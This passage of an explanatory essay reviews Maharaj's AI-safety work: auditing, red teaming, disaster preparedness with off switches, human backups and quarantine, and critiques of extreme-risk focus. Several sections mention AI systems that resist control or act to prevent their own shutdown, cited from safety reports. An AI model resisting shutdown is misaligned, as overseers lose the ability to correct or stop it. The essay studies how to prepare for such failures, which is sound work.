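The agency used two standard questionnaires to score risk, one completed by parents and one by caseworkers. Moon and colleagues trained 14 models to predict whether a child would return to the birth parents, using these scores, the topics in caseworkers' notes, or both. More than 80% of cases ended in a return. The best model using only scores was right 86.4% of the time, the same accuracy as another model that predicted a return in every case. The best score-based model identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. A model using the notes identified 35.7% but was less accurate overall.

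The comparison between scores and notes is weak because it rests on very few families. The sample sizes imply that 16.7% was one case out of six and 35.7% was five out of 14. The study also tested the researchers' own models, so an algorithm that an agency uses might do better or worse. Still, one model had high accuracy despite having learned nothing useful, which is a clear warning to anyone buying such an algorithm. Based on these results and earlier interviews and field studies, the researchers recommend moving away from prediction and using the notes to understand how families and caseworkers experience the system.

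### Who should check developers' claims?

Developers usually have the best access to their systems and the most to lose from bad results. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) compare this with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws and institutions behind it rather than its publicity. They wanted AI developers to make claims specific enough for others to check. Maharaj was one of 59 authors, though according to the report, being listed does not imply agreement with all of it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the proposals, and Maharaj was one of its 12 authors.

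Independent auditing is central to both papers. An auditor would see a company's confidential material and report whether the company's claims were true. Auditors would need audit trails, which are records such as where training data came from and what risk assessments found. They could also run unit tests. Avin and colleagues add that audits build trust only if the auditors are trustworthy and a failed audit has real consequences. Neither paper settles who should pay for audits.

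Both papers also recommend red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bounties for outsiders who discover bias or safety problems. Another proposal is to share reports of AI incidents. Most companies prefer not to report their own failures, because they alone would be embarrassed while their competitors would also learn from the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral organization could collect reports and remove the companies' names.

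Some of this has become practice. Red teaming was becoming more common in 2021, and the largest AI developers now do it routinely before major releases. Twitter offered bounties in 2021 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, had already started a public database of AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when Avin and colleagues wrote, became law in 2024. Its duties take effect in stages. It requires logs and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems, but it lets many developers assess their own compliance.

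Independent auditing has made less progress. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers still cannot tell responsible AI from imitations, and calls for independent certification. It also criticizes evaluations for examining a model and its outputs but not what happens when people use it. For example, an audit of COVI's predictor alone could have confirmed its accuracy without showing whether people in Montréal would stay home after a warning.

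## How does Maharaj propose to prepare for AI disasters, and do the proposals hold up?

Testing and auditing can catch some failures before an AI system spreads, but others will get through. On 23 April 2025, at a workshop in Singapore run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Maharaj gave a five-minute talk on preparing for the worst of them, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025). Maharaj argued that people should now expect AI disasters, that society is less ready for them than for climate disasters, and that safety measures should carry little risk of their own. Maharaj ended by inviting help with writing a full report. As of December 2026, Maharaj does not appear to have published one, so most of the proposals still have only a sentence or less of explanation.

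### Why expect disasters?

In 2016, researchers on climate and ecological risk already assumed that disasters were happening and planned accordingly. Maharaj says that avoiding every AI disaster still seemed possible then, but that this hope now looks naive. Some people in AI safety almost want a disaster because they think nothing else will make the public take the risks seriously. Maharaj doubts that a disaster would have that effect, given how the world has responded to climate disasters. In the talk, Maharaj instead aims for a "Goldilocks disaster", one that people learn from, that causes as little suffering as possible, and that does not set off others.

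Whether we should expect disasters depends on what counts as one, which the talk doesn't define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report with Maharaj on its steering committee, expects advanced AI to cause some incidents and wider harm even with safeguards in place. But incidents can be small, so catastrophes aren't nearly certain just because incidents are. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. Preparing for a catastrophe can still make sense if it is unlikely, just as it can make sense to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

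The claim that governments are unprepared has good support. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the American research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues studied cases where people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no common framework for analysing such cases, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

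The comparison with climate disasters is harder to check, because nobody has a common scale for the two. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators might be how much the country relies on digital services, how quickly organizations install security fixes, and how many specialists it is training. When the researchers tried this on Australia, they found specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles, but could not say whether the country was prepared enough, because they had no baseline. Maharaj's comparison is therefore a judgement by someone who has worked on both kinds of risk.

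### What are the proposals?

Maharaj based the list on experience in ecological modelling. Each measure should work at several scales, from one person to a whole country, and success at one scale should support the others. For example, a town recovers more easily if its households can manage a week without their banking apps. The examples in this table are invented and set in a city whose hospitals use AI to read scans, assign beds and order drugs.

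| Proposal | Invented example |
|---|---|
| AI-free safe zones, physical and online | One clinic and one staff message board operate without AI |
| More diverse decision-makers | Nurses and patients help decide which systems the hospitals buy |
| Human backups | Radiologists regularly read scans unaided, so they can take over |
| Off switches | Each hospital can disconnect a system within minutes |
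| Decentralized resources | Every district keeps its own drugs and generators |
| Multiple redundancy | Pharmacists can order drugs by software, phone or paper |
| Warning systems | A rise in misread scans at one hospital alerts the others |
| Drills | Staff practise working for a day without AI |
| Quarantine | Hospitals isolate a faulty system until engineers have checked it |

Maharaj wants more diverse decision-makers because a uniform group is prone to groupthink and can miss important problems. Drills and quarantine combine the other measures. Drills are useful because a backup that nobody has practised using may not work in an emergency.

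Other researchers have proposed similar preparations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends "disaster resilience plans" in which governments and companies settle in advance who will do what, and Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises.

Maharaj's list also has the advantage of not depending on a particular disaster. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe how planning for one kind of disaster can fail. Influenza topped the United Kingdom's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's pandemic preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The researchers suggest considering many scenarios and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. A hospital that can work without AI is better prepared whether the cause is a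 bad update, a cyberattack or a system that resists control.

### Why would an off switch need a backup?

Maharaj argues that off switches will not work in practice without AI-free zones, diverse decision-makers and human backups. If a system has become essential, switching it off costs so much money that whoever controls the switch will probably leave it on.

Suppose officials see a 10% chance that the hospitals' AI system is about to cause $2 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $200 million. If the hospitals cannot function without the system, and switching it off would cost $500 million, the officials have a financial reason to wait. They have a reason to act if staff can take over and the cost falls to $50 million. The figures are invented, but a backup can change the decision in this way even when the danger stays the same.

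AI-free zones and human backups both make a shutdown less disruptive. Maharaj does not explain how diverse decision-makers help, but one plausible reason is that people who do not profit from a system will be more willing to turn it off.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, independently reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know society can withstand it. The most drastic response he considers is cutting power to critical infrastructure, which could itself be catastrophic, so he prioritizes food, medicines and electricity.

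For accidents, such as automated systems competing for energy faster than people can intervene, Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. These would avoid part of the problem, because nobody would need the courage to flip a switch during a crisis. But people would still have to agree beforehand on when the breaker trips, and a company that fears the cost of a shutdown will want a high threshold. Backups would make a lower threshold easier to accept.

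Backups also don't solve the technical difficulties of shutting down an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the international report, notes that a system may run in many places at once, that something else may have to take over a critical task such as driving, and that some systems may act to prevent a shutdown. Maharaj's argument is best read as a claim that an off switch needs backups in addition to good engineering.

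### How much does redundancy help?

Redundancy can be very effective if the backups are independent. As an illustration, suppose a hospital has three backups and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. The chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance of a single event that disables all three at once, such as a fault in software they share. In the other 95% of cases they fail independently, as before:

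0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

The risk is about 50 times as high. Adding a fourth backup with the same weakness would lower it only to about 5.0%, while cutting the chance of the shared failure to 1% would lower it to about 1.1%. Reducing the shared weakness therefore lowers the risk more here than adding another backup.

Shared failures are a realistic worry with AI because even rival products may depend on the same model. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that when developers build many applications on a few large models, harm can spread between areas that used to be separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an unexpected combination of failures could defeat several protections at once, and says that essential functions may need independent backups.

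This is a good reason to want human backups, since people tend to fail differently from software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists keeping people involved as a way to maintain critical functions when AI fails. But people can share a weakness too. If every radiologist in the city has trained with the same AI assistant and rarely reads a scan alone, they may all struggle when it goes down.

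Keeping people in practice costs money, and in the talk Maharaj does not estimate how much or say who should pay. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that the market is unlikely to provide enough resilience because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever invests in it. A bank that keeps clerks who can process payments by hand pays all their wages, but its competitors and their customers also benefit if the payment system survives a crisis. A bank that dismisses its clerks can charge lower fees. Human backups will therefore probably need public money or a legal requirement, at least for essential services, and Maharaj's list includes neither.

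### Is fragmentation a strength?

Maharaj told the workshop that "we almost want a fragmented ecosystem," meaning many overlapping measures at many scales. This was a reply to an earlier speaker called Mark, probably Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who had spoken about how AI companies resist regulation.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) offers some support with a model that treats AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, as a population that grows when their attempts to gain resources succeed and shrinks when defences remove them. If the agents collaborate, the population takes off once it passes a critical size, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. If that size were 1,000, a single network of 2,500 agents would grow, but five isolated networks of 500 would each shrink. Quarantine and decentralization could then stop an outbreak that no single off switch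 could reach. The model is deliberately simple, and the paper proposes finding the threshold by gradually deploying larger groups of agents and testing them at each stage. Both this model and the risk indicators that Geist and colleagues derived from ecological models use ecology more specifically than the talk's appeal to complex systems does.

Much of the other work on AI emergencies stresses coordination instead. Somani and colleagues found that a fragmented understanding of the risks makes early warning harder. Gruetzemacher calls international coordination essential when a system crosses borders. The 2026 Singapore report says coalitions usually handle AI risks better than single companies or countries.

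Mengesha and colleagues rated capabilities that governments might need in scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. One rule, called "no-regret", favours measures that help without backfiring, which resembles Maharaj's preference for low-risk measures. But when the researchers counted only actions that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%. These results are tentative because the team covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and no more than two people rated each.

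The two views are compatible if backups are separate and warnings are shared. Ten cities can each keep their own drug supplies and manual procedures while agreeing on what counts as an emergency and whom to call. Quarantine requires more agreement, since a faulty system can return through any network that fails to disconnect it. Maharaj's "fragmented ecosystem" is therefore good advice for stocks and backups but poor advice for warnings and quarantine.

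### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Maharaj argues that safety research carries risks of its own. Work on alignment, robustness and scalable oversight (ways for people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones) can end up simply making AI more capable. Bad actors could also use the results of tests and of interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, to improve their own systems. Maharaj still calls these lines of research "great", but wants researchers to weigh their risks.

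Safety research can raise risk by speeding up AI development. For example, Maharaj's loss-curve method for finding wrong labels also made training much faster in one experiment. Robustness research can also raise risk because a system that copes with unfamiliar conditions is useful in more places. More people then rely on it, so any failure that still occurs affects more of them.

Less than a year before the talk, *Science* published a paper that Maharaj co-wrote with 24 others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) named robustness and interpretability among the areas where AI needs breakthroughs, which seems to conflict with the talk. The positions are consistent if the research is both necessary and risky, as research on dangerous viruses can be, but the talk does not say how to decide which projects are worth the risk. Avoiding the research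 is also risky because, according to the *Science* paper, more capable AI systems will eventually get past human-made defences, and stronger AI-based defences will first require safe and aligned AI.

The talk's proposals are less safe than Maharaj suggests. Patients at an AI-free clinic could miss out on a more accurate diagnosis. People learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms, and a government with the power to quarantine computer networks could use it to silence opponents. Stockpiles, drills and human backups carry fewer such risks and seem the best places to start.

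### Positions taken with others

Maharaj has also contributed to several collective statements on AI risk. These are weaker evidence of Maharaj's personal views than the talk, because they show what Maharaj was willing to put their name to alongside others.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, is the closest to Maharaj's own work. Maharaj is the last of its 22 authors, and the paper credits Maharaj with major contributions to both its direction and its writing. It links four characteristics with greater agency:

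- *underspecification*, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
- *directness of impact*, or how far it acts on the world without a person in between
- *goal-directedness*, or how far it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective
- *long-term planning*, or how far its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

A search engine, for example, helps someone write a literature review, but a more agentic system can write one from the topic alone. The paper warns of harms that build up slowly from decisions that each look minor. It cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. It also warns that communities could lose the power to govern themselves as they hand decisions to such systems.

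The researchers answer three objections. The first is that calling software an agent excuses the people behind it. They reply that an employer can be liable for an employee's actions. The second is that many AI systems don't work. They reply that hype and investment lead companies to deploy them anyway. The third is that such research treats AI progress as inevitable. They reply that people can campaign to ban a system while also working to limit its harm. They were right that agents were likely to spread. The 2026 Singapore report describes a sharp increase in deployment during 2025.

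Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make broader demands. They warn of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and developers to be responsible for showing that their plans keep risk acceptable. Like Maharaj's talk, the paper draws on climate change, and they warn that the decades it took to confront that problem could be too long for AI.

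*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges, grouped under scientific understanding, development and deployment methods, and the technology's relation to society. Maharaj was one of more than 40 authors.

The Singapore reports come from a wider group. Maharaj was one of eight members of the expert planning committee that drafted the first edition for a conference on 26 April 2025, three days after the talk. More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended, and the committee revised the draft after their comments. *The Singapore Consensus* covers technical research and leaves out policy. The first edition gives societal resilience only a short passage at the end of its chapter on control. The 2026 edition makes it a fourth main area of research, on the grounds that the growing number of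 incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. This brings the report closer to Maharaj's position, although there is no evidence that the talk caused the change. The 2026 section on incident response recommends shared incident reports and better recovery by institutions, but not AI-free zones or human backups.

### The case against focusing on extreme risk

Critics doubt that the evidence justifies so much attention to catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. They found the debate fragmented and its bold claims often unsupported, including speculative calculations of the likelihood of catastrophe. A long list of distinguished signatories does not make up for the missing evidence, since experts can share the same untested assumptions.

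A researcher who spends a year on a hypothetical loss of control also has less time for people whom a hiring tool or a welfare algorithm has already treated unfairly. Critics can add that dramatic warnings make AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are and draw attention away from the companies' present conduct. The 2026 Singapore report takes extreme risks seriously, but it also supplies some of the best evidence for this view. It says that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the kinds of problems behind some prominent incidents of the previous year, but market incentives were too weak to prevent them. More enforcement might have helped the victims of those incidents sooner than more research on future systems.

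Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reply that present and future harms often share causes and solutions, so the choice between them is "not a question of either/or". That is true of some measures, such as incident reporting and liability for harm. It is a less convincing defence of spending a third of research budgets, because money spent on one project is not available for another.

Maharaj's preparedness list is easier to defend against these critics than the collective papers are. Hospitals that can work without AI would cope better with an ordinary power cut or ransomware attack, even if no AI catastrophe ever came. The case is weakest for measures useful only in an extreme emergency, such as the power to disconnect whole networks. Justifying those measures requires better evidence of how likely such an emergency is than either the talk or the collective papers provide.
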